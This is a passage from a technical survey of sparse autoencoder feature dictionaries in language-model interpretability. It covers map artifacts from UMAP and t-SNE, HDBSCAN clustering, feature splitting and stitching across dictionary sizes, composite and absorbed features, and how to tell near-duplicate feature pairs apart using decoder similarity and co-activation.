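The area of a cluster does not show how similar its features are. Each feature has its own scale $\sigma_i$, so a family with cosines near 0.9 can occupy as much of the map as one with cosines near 0.3. A large cluster may just contain more features. The area also depends on the min-dist setting, which McInnes and colleagues describe as essentially aesthetic.

Gaps in a UMAP map also don't measure how different the features on either side are, because UMAP creates gaps by pushing unlinked features apart. A feature in a crowded area may not be closely related to any other feature. For example, the isolated feature in the table has a link of weight 1, which pulls it towards its nearest neighbour.

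t-SNE has a similar problem with outliers. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, prove that it cannot draw one point very far from all the others, and their experiments show distant outliers ending up inside clusters.

They also prove that the strength of clustering can't be inferred from a t-SNE map. Adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the possible maps unchanged, as does multiplying every distance by a constant. For decoder directions of length 1, the squared distance between two features is $2 - 2s_{ij}$. Now suppose that a second dictionary has the same pattern of cosines, but each is a tenth as large. Its squared distances are

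$$2 - 0.2\,s_{ij} = 0.1\,(2 - 2s_{ij}) + 1.8$$

This is the original squared distance multiplied by one constant plus another constant, so both dictionaries have the same t-SNE maps, even though family members might have cosines of 0.6 in one and 0.06 in the other. UMAP with cosine distance also produces the same maps for both, because $d_{ij} - \rho_i$ and $\sigma_i$ both shrink by a factor of ten and every link weight stays the same.

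Most decoder directions in an SAE dictionary are nearly perpendicular to each other and therefore nearly the same distance apart. Bergam and colleagues show that t-SNE can turn points like these into any map it is capable of producing. Starting with 200 equidistant points, they obtained strikingly different maps by changing the squared distances by at most about 1%. Clear clusters on a map can therefore appear even when the cosines differ only slightly. Bergam and colleagues chose their changes deliberately, so the result doesn't mean that an ordinary dictionary map is arbitrary.

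*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses UMAP mainly for exploration, to map the decoder directions of SAEs trained on models that detect suicidal thoughts in text.

Yan and colleagues supplement UMAP with a "ball mapper" graph, which groups features in the full space. The algorithm covers the features with balls of a chosen radius. Each ball becomes a node, and two nodes are linked if their balls share a feature. One example node, where the food and animal features meet, contains features for sugar, honey and bees. In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, UMAP showed two main clusters of features for everyday concepts, whereas the ball mapper showed several smaller ones.

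A node's position on the page does not affect which features it contains, which is an advantage over UMAP. But the radius of the balls has a large effect on the graph, much as a pruning threshold does, and a path of overlapping balls can connect features that have little in common. Yan and colleagues found a path of this kind between computer science and mathematics, in which each node may be related only to its neighbors.

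### Clusters from HDBSCAN

A clustering algorithm can group the visible clumps on a map, but these groups may not be families of related features. HDBSCAN is a common choice because it does not need the number of clusters in advance and can leave points ungrouped. It estimates how crowded the space is around each point from the distance to one of its nearest neighbours. It then joins points at gradually looser thresholds, keeps groups that persist over a wide range of thresholds, and labels the remaining points as noise.

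*HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters* is an informal report on SAEs for every layer of GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. It applies HDBSCAN to the full decoder directions, using cosine similarity, and then uses UMAP to display the result. Because the clustering comes first, UMAP cannot have created the clusters.

Some of the clusters are easy to interpret. In layer 0 of GPT-2 small, one cluster has 17 features for compass directions, including "northern", "southern" and "Western". A cluster in layer 5 has features for days of the week and one for "Yesterday", and a PCA of this cluster shows the circular arrangement that Engels and colleagues had found. Another cluster has five features for different uses of the word "side", which are related more by the word than by meaning.

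The cluster labels in layer 5 go up to at least 1,296, so HDBSCAN found well over a thousand groups there. The post shows a few selected examples of these groups but doesn't score them against random groups. HDBSCAN left most features ungrouped. In Gemma 2 2B, it classed more than 90% of features as noise in every layer. In GPT-2 small, it put about 35% of features in clusters in the best layer and fewer in the others.

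Such high noise shares are unsurprising when most directions are nearly perpendicular, since few parts of the space are dense. The ungrouped features may still be meaningful. Running HDBSCAN on the full directions is a reasonable way to find the tightest families in these dictionaries, but it cannot divide a whole dictionary into families.

*Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) uses the opposite order for an SAE trained on a model of brain recordings. It represents each feature by its activations while an animal saw moving stripes, reduces these activations with UMAP, and then clusters the result with HDBSCAN. The average activations of 14 features grouped this way are selective for particular stripe orientations and frequencies. This is some evidence that the features belong together, because averaging features with unrelated preferences would probably blur the pattern.

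Still, clustering after UMAP is riskier. UMAP gives isolated features strong links and draws them near others, so HDBSCAN can find a dense group where the original space has none. HDBSCAN may then label fewer features as noise, which could be mistaken for an improvement. McInnes and colleagues show that, when $k$ is small, UMAP turns chance irregularities into apparent structure even for points scattered uniformly at random through a cube.

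### A comparison on an image model

Language models have few agreed feature families to check a map against. InceptionV1, an image classifier, is a better test because researchers had already sorted the features of its early layers into families, such as curve detectors. Many of these families contain the same detector at different orientations. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) compares maps of one such layer from an ordinary SAE and from a variant called a group crosscoder.

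The group crosscoder takes the activations for one image and reconstructs the activations for 32 versions of it, which are 16 rotations, each with and without a mirror flip. Each feature's decoder vector has 32 blocks, one for each version. To compare two features, Gorton rearranges the blocks of one as if the input image had been rotated or flipped, and takes the highest cosine similarity over all 32 arrangements. Two curve detectors with different orientations can then count as almost identical.

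Gorton used UMAP to reduce these similarities to four dimensions, then ran it again to reduce them to two. The resulting clusters largely matched the known families. The cluster for divots and corners was arranged by how angular or curved its features were. The ordinary SAE's map had meaningful structure within families, for example among curve detectors, but the boundaries between families were less clear.

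The two maps also used different similarity measures, so the comparison does not show that the group crosscoder learned better-separated features. For the ordinary SAE, Gorton used plain cosine similarity, which may be low for two curve detectors at right angles to each other. A fairer test would allow for rotations and flips in both maps. Gorton describes a way to do this for an ordinary SAE, by recording each feature's activations on all rotated and flipped versions of many images, but reports no results from it.

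Using cosine similarity for the second UMAP is also questionable. UMAP's layout depends only on distances between points, so shifting the whole four-dimensional layout would not change the first UMAP's fit. It would change the input to the second, because cosine similarity depends on where the origin is. The families might still separate with ordinary distances, but the published maps don't show whether they would, and Gorton judged the separation by eye.

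### Checking a map

Drawing the map with several random seeds shows which features remain neighbours. The maps may be rotated or arranged differently, so it is better to compare each feature's neighbour list than its coordinates. Some runs should also start from random positions. If every run starts from the same eigenvectors, clusters may keep their places for that reason alone.

McInnes and colleagues tested the stability of UMAP and t-SNE by mapping random subsets of a dataset and aligning the results with a map of the whole. UMAP was considerably more stable. But that dataset had a million points with only 17 measurements each, so the result may not hold for a few thousand nearly perpendicular decoder directions.

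Stability alone is not enough, since a map can make the same mistake every time. We can measure accuracy by comparing each feature's $k$ nearest neighbours in the full space, $N_i$, with its $k$ nearest neighbours on the map, $M_i$:

$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{|N_i \cap M_i|}{k}$$

A value of 0.4 with $k = 15$ means that the map keeps, on average, six of each feature's 15 true neighbours. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, random positions would give about 0.0009, so even a poor map can score far above chance. The score for each feature is more useful than the average, because a map may preserve a few tight families well and scatter most other features. Colouring the points by their scores shows which areas to trust.

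The last check is to apply UMAP, with the same settings, to the random directions used as a baseline for cosines. If HDBSCAN runs on the dictionary's map, it should also run on the random one. Clumps in the random map come from the method, so similar clumps in the dictionary's map are not evidence of families. Because UMAP can make strong and weak families look alike, the comparison should include the nearest-neighbour cosines between the original vectors for each map.

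## Following features as the dictionary grows

In feature splitting, several narrower features in a larger dictionary replace one feature in a smaller dictionary for the same layer. We call the broad feature the parent and the narrow ones its children, although here they belong to different SAEs. Children of one parent are likely to be related, so splits can reveal families without a clustering algorithm. Splitting also makes it unclear which level the language model itself represents.

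Bricken and colleagues reported the first examples of feature splitting in 2023. A base64 feature in one dictionary split into three in a larger one, for letters, for digits, and for base64 text that encodes ASCII characters. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found that a larger dictionary had features for particular chemical elements that a smaller one did not represent. A feature that appears only in the larger dictionary can therefore be a more specific version of a feature in the smaller one, or it can represent something new.

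### Matching features between two dictionaries

The first step is to match each feature in the larger dictionary to the feature in the smaller one whose decoder direction has the highest cosine similarity to its own. Searching in this direction can match seven weekday features to the same parent in the smaller dictionary, whereas searching from the parent would return only the closest of the seven.

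In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask matched dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 features for layer 8 of GPT-2 small in this way. Both dictionaries have a feature that fires strongly on the word "with", and their decoder directions have a cosine of 0.99. The larger dictionary also has a feature for "make sure", but its closest match in the smaller one is a feature for words like "suggest" and "note", with a cosine of 0.35. The nearest of 768 random directions in 768 dimensions would reach about 0.13, so the two features are somewhat similar, but not enough to call one a version of the other.

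The second step is to run both SAEs on the same text and compare when their features fire, because two features can write the same direction on unrelated tokens. A child should fire almost only where its parent does, and the children together should cover most of the parent's firings. It also helps to count how often the children fire together. A commenter on Bussmann and Leask's post pointed out that children that rarely fire together are probably separate variants of a concept, while those that often do may mark out a continuous space, as red, green and blue do for colour.

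### An ideal split and real ones

Suvorikova and colleagues work out what these measurements would show in an idealised split. The parent fires with activation $z$. The larger dictionary divides the parent's tokens among several children, which keep its direction and its activation. Let $m = \mathbb{E}[z^2]$, and let $m_1$ be the part of this average that comes from the first child's tokens. Parent and child have equal activations on those tokens, and the child is silent elsewhere, so their activation similarity is

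$$\frac{m_1}{\sqrt{m\,m_1}} = \sqrt{\frac{m_1}{m}}$$

With two equal children, this is $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$. All the decoder similarities are 1, and the children never fire together. Count-based scores behave similarly. If the parent fires on 200 of 10,000 tokens and each child fires on a different 100 of those, the parent and child have a Jaccard similarity of 0.5 and a phi of 0.70, while the phi between the children is −0.01.

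Activation similarity falls as the number of children grows. It is 0.38 for each of seven equal children and 0.14 for each of fifty, even though the split is still perfect. A threshold of 0.7 would reject every child with less than about half of the parent's squared activation. A better test is how often the parent fires when the child does, because this stays at 100% however many children there are.

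As with the Arabic feature split by position in the sentence, the loss stays the same, so the SAE gains nothing from an ideal split. In real splits, the children's directions usually differ, because each child can add what is specific to its own tokens. Bussmann and Leask found a weekday feature in the 768-feature dictionary that splits into features for the individual days in a dictionary of 49,152. Its direction seemed close to the mean of the days' directions. If a parent is exactly the mean of $n$ children whose pairwise cosines are all $c$, its cosine with each child is

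$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\,c}{n}}$$

This gives 0.87 for two children with $c = 0.5$, but only 0.63 for seven children with $c = 0.3$. A parent with many loosely related children may not be very close to any of them.

Firing records also depart from the ideal. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* studies SAEs trained on text embeddings, where each text has one vector. In a dictionary of 512 features, a single feature fires on nearly all words beginning with "ab", "ah" or "as" and 88% of those beginning with "ap". In a dictionary of 2,048, one feature keeps most of that feature's direction and still fires on every "ah" word, but it fires on only 24–39% of the words in the other three groups, which now have their own features. This pattern, in which a parent feature remains but no longer fires on many of the words it used to cover, is known as absorption.

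The paper breaks these directions into components, so we can estimate the cosines between them. The old "a" feature has a cosine of roughly 0.8 with the feature that kept its direction and roughly 0.4 with the new "ab" feature. The firing records show that someone who matched decoders at a threshold of 0.7 would wrongly conclude that the "a" feature had persisted unchanged and that "ab" was new.

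Suvorikova and colleagues propose a graded alternative to thresholds. They assign each feature a mass, its share of the dictionary's total squared activation, and distribute that mass over the features of the other dictionary so as to minimize a total penalty, which is larger for mass assigned to less similar features. In an ideal split considered on its own, the parent's mass divides among its children in proportion to their squared activation. In one comparison of two dictionaries, 99% of the mass of a feature for words such as "mom" and "dad" went to one counterpart but made up only 55% of the counterpart's mass, as should happen when a narrow feature matches a broader one. Their experiments compare only dictionaries of equal size, so they don't test how the method handles splits.

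### Adding features from one dictionary to another

Even a careful match doesn't show whether a feature in the larger dictionary contributes anything that the smaller one lacks. Leask and colleagues test this by **stitching**, which means moving features from one SAE into another and measuring the effect on reconstruction. If $A$ is the set of features from the smaller SAE and $B$ the set from the larger, the stitched reconstruction is

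$$\hat{x} = \alpha\, b + (1-\alpha)\, b' + \sum_{i \in A} f_i(x)\, d_i + \sum_{j \in B} f'_j(x)\, d'_j$$

where $\alpha$ is the fraction of features that come from the smaller SAE, and primes mark the activations, directions and constant vector of the larger one. Each feature keeps its own encoder, so it fires on the same tokens as before. The team used eight SAEs for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768.

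A short calculation shows what to expect when one feature is added. Let $r$ be the part of the activation vector that the smaller SAE fails to reconstruct on some token. A new feature that adds $f\,d'$ changes the squared error from $\|r\|^2$ to

$$\|r\|^2 - 2f\,(r \cdot d') + f^2$$

Ignoring the slight change in the constant vector, the error falls only if $r \cdot d'$ exceeds $f/2$, which means that more than half of what the feature adds was missing from the reconstruction. If the reconstruction already contained most of it, the stitched SAE adds the same content twice.

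Now suppose the smaller SAE has only one relevant feature, with a cosine similarity of $s$ to $d'$, and uses it optimally. That feature supplies a fraction $s^2$ of the component along $d'$, so the error falls if $s^2 < 1/2$, or $s < 0.71$. Bussmann and Leask chose a threshold of 0.7 because the effect seemed to change sign around there. They called the choice somewhat arbitrary, but this calculation gives some reason for it.

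They added each of the 1,536 features to the 768-feature SAE, one at a time:

| Closest cosine in the smaller dictionary | Error falls | Error rises | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or below ("novel") | 628 | 29 | 657 |
| Above 0.7 ("reconstruction") | 281 | 598 | 879 |

Nearly all the novel features lowered the error of the smaller, 768-feature SAE when added to it. For example, on tokens where the "make sure" feature fires, the larger, 1,536-feature SAE's error is 0.29 higher than on other tokens, but the smaller SAE's error is 0.59 higher, so the smaller SAE is missing something there. Adding all 657 novel features together lowered the smaller SAE's error by almost 10%, while the full larger SAE's error is 18% lower.

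Almost a third of the reconstruction features also lowered the error, presumably because a child can be close to its parent and still add detail. The cosine threshold predicts the wrong sign for about 20% of the features. The threshold also doesn't carry over to other models. Leask and colleagues used 0.4 for the Gemma Scope pair, based on exploratory analysis. The threshold may differ because several features can jointly supply a component. Four perpendicular features, each with a cosine of 0.4 to a new one, could supply 64% of what it adds.

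Reconstruction features should replace their counterparts in the smaller dictionary. Leask and colleagues link each feature in the larger dictionary to every feature in the smaller one whose cosine is above the threshold, then swap each connected group together. They grew the dictionary from 768 to 12,288 features in four stages, each time adding the novel features and then making the swaps. The additions raised the number of active features per token, and the swaps lowered it on average, because the finer features describe the same content with fewer active at once. Both steps improved reconstruction on average. Bussmann and Leask had reported that most individual swaps slightly raised the error. Both results could hold if a minority of swaps reduced it substantially.

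The stitching experiments are good evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete, but weaker evidence that size is the reason. Adding a feature also raises the number of active features, and an SAE with a lower sparsity penalty would have a lower error without any new dictionary entries. Bussmann and Leask ran into this problem when they combined novel features from several SAEs into one and retrained its decoder. The combined SAE had 40,214 features and reconstructed better than the original SAE with 98,304. But such combinations use far more features per token. One with 10,485 features used 110 per token, compared with 44 for the ordinary SAE with 12,288 features, and the team couldn't say whether this made the combined SAEs better or worse.

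When a feature splits, each resulting feature in the larger dictionary should have one parent in the smaller one. Leask and colleagues found that some features in the larger dictionaries were close to several features in the smaller ones, which suggests that they were combinations. Their cosine threshold of 0.7 can detect only the simplest combinations. The squared cosines between one direction and a set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so a feature can have a cosine of 0.7 with two perpendicular parents but not with three. An equal combination of three would have a cosine of 0.58 with each, and would count as novel although the smaller dictionary already has all its parts. The error test can catch such cases, because adding the combination to the smaller dictionary would supply the same content twice and raise the error. In the GPT-2 comparison, only 29 novel features raised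 the error, so at most 29 were fully redundant combinations, a small share at that dictionary size.

### What meta-SAEs find inside a feature

The SAE that broke the Einstein feature into parts such as "scientist" is a **meta-SAE**. It treats each decoder direction of another SAE as an activation vector and reconstructs it from a few directions of its own. Leask and colleagues wanted only about four active parts per direction. A TopK rule would give every direction the same number of parts, whether it is simple or complicated, so they developed BatchTopK, which fixes only the average number.

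They report that such breakdowns often make sense, and that the parts resemble features in smaller dictionaries. A large dictionary's feature for Einstein would then combine features that a small dictionary has separately.

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members have no smaller parts). They use stitching to argue that small dictionaries are incomplete, and meta-SAEs to argue that the features of large ones are not atomic. If both arguments hold, no dictionary size gives a canonical set.

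The evidence from meta-SAEs is less conclusive. Suppose the model had an indivisible direction for each scientist, and these directions were close because the model makes similar predictions after the scientists' names. A meta-SAE could lower its loss by learning the component they share, and a person would reasonably label it "scientist". The breakdown therefore shows that the directions overlap in an orderly way, but not that the model represents Einstein by combining the parts. Meta-SAEs also have a sparsity constraint, so the parts they find may themselves be combinations.

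### Merged features or composites

There are two ways to explain a split. The first is that the narrow features may match real underlying features, which the small dictionary merges because it has too few entries. If an SAE has only one feature for all the weekdays, it reduces its error most by pointing that feature near their mean, which fits what Bussmann and Leask found. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* gives a more striking example. In a dictionary of 4,096 features, one feature fires on the word "transform", electrical transformers, geometric transformations and a question about characters from the *Transformers* franchise. A dictionary of 131,072 features has separate features for these. The small dictionary probably merges them because they share a word, and few people would take the merged feature as the real concept.

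Alternatively, the broad features may be real, and the large dictionary may contain composites of them. Training would favour these composites because one active "blue square" feature incurs a lower sparsity penalty than "blue" and "square" active together, and a larger dictionary has room for more of them. The features with several parents and the results of meta-SAEs support this explanation.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* argues that one family can go through both stages. Take a model with perpendicular directions for "pet", "cat" and "dog", and suppose that half of the texts in this family activate "pet" and "cat" and the other half "pet" and "dog", always at strength 1. The best dictionary depends on how many features the family gets:

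| Features for the family | What they represent | Active per text | Squared length reconstructed | Cosine between directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly pet, with some cat and dog | 1 | 75% | – |
| 2 | Pet-and-cat, pet-and-dog | 1 | 100% | 0.5 |
| 3 | Pet, cat, dog | 2 | 100% | 0 |

A small dictionary with only one feature for the family merges its members. With two features, it has composites, and no feature fires for pets in general. With three, the broad feature returns alongside the narrow ones. The paper therefore predicts that parent features lost to splitting should reappear in large enough dictionaries, and that both the broad and narrow levels are real. It explains the neighbours of Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature the same way, as composites that share a component for the San Francisco area.

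In this simple example, however, an SAE gains nothing by moving from two features to three. The composites already reconstruct everything with one active feature and, like "blue square", have a lower L1 penalty. Separate features become worthwhile when strengths vary. If a text has "pet" at strength 1 and "cat" at strength 2, the pet-and-cat composite can reconstruct only 90% of the squared length, because it always adds the two in equal amounts, while the separate features still reconstruct all of it.

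The coloured-shapes example of Leask and colleagues works because blue and square are each either present or absent, whereas the main theorems in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* assume that strengths vary freely, so that no fixed mixture can replace its parts. The paper proves that, under this and other conditions, any dictionary that describes every input exactly with fewer features than the true set must use at least twice as many active features on some input. It also proves that smaller, approximate dictionaries recover the most common underlying features first. Whether the strengths of properties in a real model vary enough to satisfy the assumption is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between families.

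The number of active features matters as much as the size of the dictionary. An SAE that can activate only one feature for the pet family will learn composites however large its dictionary is. This might explain why Leask and colleagues found composites in large dictionaries. In their GPT-2 series, the average number of active features stayed between 42 and 44 while the dictionary grew from 3,072 to 98,304. If the model combines more properties than that on a typical token, the newer theory predicts composites. Retraining the largest SAE with a weaker sparsity penalty and repeating the meta-SAE analysis would test this directly.

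### Evidence from larger dictionaries

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* uses TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, one from Google's Gemini family and one called Nemotron. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each of five larger dictionaries. Far fewer would have matched in all five if larger dictionaries kept splitting every feature. When the paper matched features by the correlation of their activations instead, 60% had matches in all five for Gemini and 66% for Nemotron. More common features were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

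Some directions have no match even when the dictionary size stays the same and only the random start changes. For Gemini, 87% of directions in the 4,096-feature dictionary had a match in another dictionary of that size with a different random start, while 73% persisted through all the larger sizes. At 32,768 features, the figures were 55% and 49%. Most of the failure to persist at 32,768 features may therefore have little to do with splitting, because a new random start changes almost as many directions.

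A feature can keep its direction as the dictionary grows but stop firing on some of the words it used to detect. The "a" feature kept most of its direction between 512 and 2,048 features but lost most of its firings on three groups of words. In the series for Gemini, the best feature for words beginning with "a" became less accurate as the dictionary grew, then recovered at the largest sizes. The SAEs with more features also had more active features per text, and the dip disappeared when the researchers gave the smaller SAEs the same number as the largest. The recovery therefore probably reflects the number of active features rather than the return of a lost parent. The paper concludes that splitting may be due mainly to allowing too few active features.

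The largest dictionary contains both broad and narrow features. A search for features that fire mostly where a more common one does found 114,762 parent-and-child pairs in it, including chains such as food, potatoes and hash browns. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that growth simply replaces broad features with narrow ones. It does not prove that every broad feature is an underlying one, since an SAE can learn any grouping that lowers its loss.

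Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked the features in each of their Gemma 2 2B dictionaries by average squared activation and kept only the top ones. About 16,000 features from a dictionary of 65,000 reconstructed better than a dictionary trained at the smaller size, which fits the idea that large dictionaries retain the most important content of small ones. But the same number of features from a dictionary of 32,000 did better than both. Peter and Søgaard think feature splitting is the likely cause, because when a useful feature has split into several, the cut can keep some of them and drop the others. They didn't measure splitting, and all their SAEs trained on only 50 million tokens, so the largest might also have been less well trained.

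### The fall in similarity between letter features

If close siblings are composites with a shared part, their directions should move apart once the dictionary learns that part separately. The letter features can be used to test this. In the 2,048-feature dictionary, the "ab" and "ap" features both contain some of the general "a" direction, with weights of 0.36 and 0.34, which adds about 0.12 to their cosine. In the largest dictionary, "a" has its own feature, so the "ab" and "ap" features don't have to include it.

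The median cosine between letter features falls from 0.14 in the smaller Gemini dictionary to 0.01 in the larger, which fits this account. Cosines between random directions in the 3,072 dimensions of these embeddings have a standard deviation of 0.018, so the first median is about eight standard deviations above zero and the second is indistinguishable from chance. The letter features in the larger dictionary are just as related in meaning, but a search by decoder similarity would no longer find them.

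Size was not the only thing that changed, however:

| Setting | Smaller SAE | Larger SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 32,768 | 131,072 |
| Active features per text | 64 | 128 |
| Training steps | 1 million | 2 million |
| Weight of the auxiliary loss | 0.25 | 1.0 |

The auxiliary loss trains features that have stopped firing to reconstruct what the active ones miss. The researchers raised its weight because too many features in the largest Gemini SAE were dead without the increase. Any of these changes could affect the angles. The number of active features is the most likely alternative explanation to size, because raising it was enough to remove the dip in the "a" feature's accuracy. The researchers also trained a 32,768-feature Gemini SAE with 128 active features, and the median cosine in that dictionary would help separate the two causes.

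A positive cosine between siblings doesn't prove that they are composites, either. When a child fires only alongside its parent, the SAE can subtract some of the parent's direction from the child's and make up for it by activating the parent more strongly:

$$z_p\, p + z_c\, c = (z_p + \lambda z_c)\, p + z_c\,(c - \lambda p)$$

The two sides reconstruct the same vector with the same features firing, for any positive $\lambda$. If $p$ and the children's own directions are perpendicular unit vectors, two siblings that both subtract $\lambda p$ have a cosine of $\lambda^2/(1+\lambda^2)$. For $\lambda = 0.5$ this is 0.2, above the median at 32,768 features. The sign of the cosine with the parent distinguishes the two cases, because composites contain some of the parent's direction and these siblings contain its opposite.

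The two theories lead to different advice. Leask and colleagues recommend training SAEs of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* recommends larger dictionaries with enough active features, but its experiments cover only embeddings of whole texts, and it suggests trying other representations next. Until someone tests the layers inside a language model, a researcher can check a family of features by retraining the SAE at the same size with more active features. If a general feature returns and its narrower relatives move apart, the close directions in the original dictionary were probably composites.

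## Near-duplicates and how to tell them from other close pairs

A dictionary can learn the same feature twice. Like composites, these duplicates have close directions, and a researcher may want to merge them. Many counts of duplicates rely on decoder similarity alone. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), for example, counts the features whose cosine similarity to their nearest neighbour exceeds a threshold, on the grounds that highly similar directions are likely duplicates.

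Two features are true duplicates only if they fire on the same tokens as well as add the same vector. Switch SAEs illustrate why matching decoder directions are not enough. A switch SAE consists of several smaller SAEs, called experts, and sends each activation vector to only one of them. If a property occurs in vectors that go to two experts, each expert needs its own feature for it. The two features can have identical directions, but they never fire on the same token, and deleting either one would leave an expert unable to reconstruct the property.

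### Crossing decoder similarity with co-activation

| | Usually fire on the same token | Seldom fire on the same token |
|---|---|---|
| High decoder similarity | True duplicates | Split siblings or shards |
| Low decoder similarity | Parts of a composite concept | Unrelated features |

Split siblings divide a concept into recognisable subtypes, such as individual days for "weekday", while shards divide it by something that has little to do with the concept. Zhang and Wang, who introduced the term **feature sharding**, imagine several colour features with nearly the same direction, each firing only with a certain kind of gendered language or in a certain grammatical role. One of them fires whenever colour matters to the model's output, so someone tracing the output back to features would find "colour in this context" and might never notice that the model uses colour in general.

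The bottom row is less conclusive than the top. "Blue" and "square" fire together on blue squares because they are parts of one description, but two perpendicular features can also fire together only because their subjects occur in the same texts. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, features form modules by co-activation even though their directions are almost perpendicular. The nearly perpendicular letter features in the largest embedding dictionary show that "unrelated" is only a default.

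### When one firing record contains the other

The table does not cover pairs in which a narrow feature fires only where a broader one does. To find them, we need each feature's **containment** in the other, the share of its firings on which the other also fires. In the co-activation example, containment was 0.8 for the narrower feature and 0.4 for the broader one.

Jaccard similarity can't replace the two containments. A child that fires 50 times, always within its parent's 1,000 firings, has a Jaccard similarity of 0.05 with the parent. Two features that fire 100 times each and share only ten tokens also have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.05.

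Containment is also a possible sign of absorption, but only while the absorption is incomplete. The general feature goes silent on the cases it loses, so containment falls as absorption proceeds. In the idealised model of Suvorikova and colleagues, absorption is complete and the two features never fire together. If the general component is $c$ times as strong as the specific one on the absorbed tokens, the cosine between the general feature and the specific feature that absorbed it is

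$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+c^2}}$$

Decoder similarity exceeds 0.7 once the two components are about equally strong. A completely absorbed pair can therefore have the same measurements as a pair of shards. To tell them apart, a researcher has to check whether the general feature fails to activate on text where its concept is clearly present, for example with a probe like the one Clarke and colleagues trained for number words.

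### Opposite directions

A pair with a cosine near −1 also needs separate treatment. The two features may be the two halves of one axis, since activations can't be negative. They usually don't fire together, so we would class them as unrelated in the table if we read a negative cosine as low similarity.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) analyzes the simplest case, an SAE that reconstructs a single number. The best SAE uses one feature if the number is usually zero, and two features with opposite directions if it is usually nonzero. This fits the finding in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that very frequent features in Gemma 2 tend to come in opposite pairs. The pairs disappear in SAEs whose activations can be negative.

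To find these pairs, *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* multiplies the cosine between two features' encoders by the cosine between their decoders, and scores each feature by its highest product with any other feature. Most features that fire on more than 30% of tokens score above 0.9. A true duplicate would score just as high, because the product is positive whether both cosines are negative or both are positive. The signs of the cosines are therefore needed to tell the two cases apart.

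Opposite directions can also belong to two unrelated concepts, as in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* reports a case in which an SAE trained on such a network learned only one feature for the shared axis. That feature had an absolute cosine similarity of 0.9997 with one of the network's properties, yet it never fired when the property was present. In the two SAEs the paper examined, the same problem accounted for every property that seemed recovered but had no causal effect.

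Firing rates help distinguish these cases. If two opposite features together cover most tokens, they are probably halves of one quantity. If both are rare, they may be separate concepts that share an axis.

### How common each kind of close pair is

Zhang and Wang apply their 0.7 threshold for redundant pairs regardless of whether the features fire together. They ranked the features in each SAE by dominance, the average share of a token's total activation that the feature supplies, and divided them into quarters. They removed features that never fired in a sample of about 12,000 tokens. In the median SAE, a feature in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many close partners as the average remaining feature (95% interval 1.51–1.74). The ratio was above 1 in 71.5% of SAEs.

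This part of the audit covers more than 600 SAEs of seven designs, trained on GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B, Pythia-160M and two other small models. Zhang and Wang also examined SAEs for models of up to 32 billion parameters, but only to test how well feature descriptions predict firing. The redundancy result may not hold at that scale.

The ratio counts partners, so one large cluster can raise it a lot. The most extreme configuration, with 65,536 ReLU features for a one-layer model of children's stories, had about 1.34 million close pairs, 99% of them within the most dominant quarter. A cluster of 1,640 features, all close to one another, would produce that many pairs with just 2.5% of the dictionary. A count of close pairs can therefore make duplication look far more widespread than it is.

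To see how close pairs fire, Zhang and Wang used a smaller sample of pairs, drawn from 136 SAEs in five families. They kept only pairs in which each feature fired at least 20 times, and SAEs with more than ten sampled pairs. They then matched close pairs with pairs from the same SAE that had similar firing counts but a cosine below 0.3:

| Firing pattern | Rule | All close pairs | Matched close pairs | Matched distant pairs |
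|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same tokens | Both containments at least 0.8 | 29.9% | 27.4% | 2.1% |
| One inside the other | One at least 0.8, the other at most 0.6 | 15.3% | 16.1% | 1.2% |
| Separate | Jaccard at most 0.1, both containments at most 0.2 | 21.5% | 21.6% | 80.0% |
| Partial overlap | Anything else | 33.3% | 34.9% | 16.7% |

Each percentage for all close pairs is an unweighted average over SAEs. Fewer than a third of close pairs look like duplicates, so deleting one feature from every pair above 0.7 would mostly delete features that do something different from their partners. Pairs in the largest group overlap only partly and fit no cell of the diagnostic table.

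The matched pairs are just as important for interpreting the 21.5%. Distant pairs normally fire separately, so separate firing alone is not evidence of sharding. Close features are much more likely than distant ones to fire together, but a fifth of them still fire separately, and this needs explaining.

Zhang and Wang also searched a different set of SAEs using a stricter definition of sharding, which requires clearly different encoders as well as separate firing. Only about 3% of close pairs qualified. The two samples differ, so we can't subtract one figure from the other, but 21.5% is probably far too high an estimate of how many close pairs are shards.

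Separate firing and close decoder directions don't show that two features share a concept. Zhang and Wang gave the contexts of separately firing pairs to GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI, without telling it which pairs were close. The model judged each pair twice, and both times it classified the features as distinct subtypes of a common parent for 13.3% of the close pairs that had matched controls and 3.3% of the controls. More than half of the pairs in each group had too little evidence to judge. The difference is in the expected direction, but it could be as small as four pairs against one, since the percentages are consistent with groups of only 30 pairs.

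The clearest examples look like siblings. In a Pythia-160M SAE, one feature fires on "they" and another on "he" and "she", a natural division of pronouns by grammatical number. The two have a decoder cosine of 0.76 and share no tokens. In a Gemma 2 2B SAE, two features with a cosine of 0.79 fire on different uses of the verb "be", as in "it is set" and "he was promoted".

### Two features for determiners

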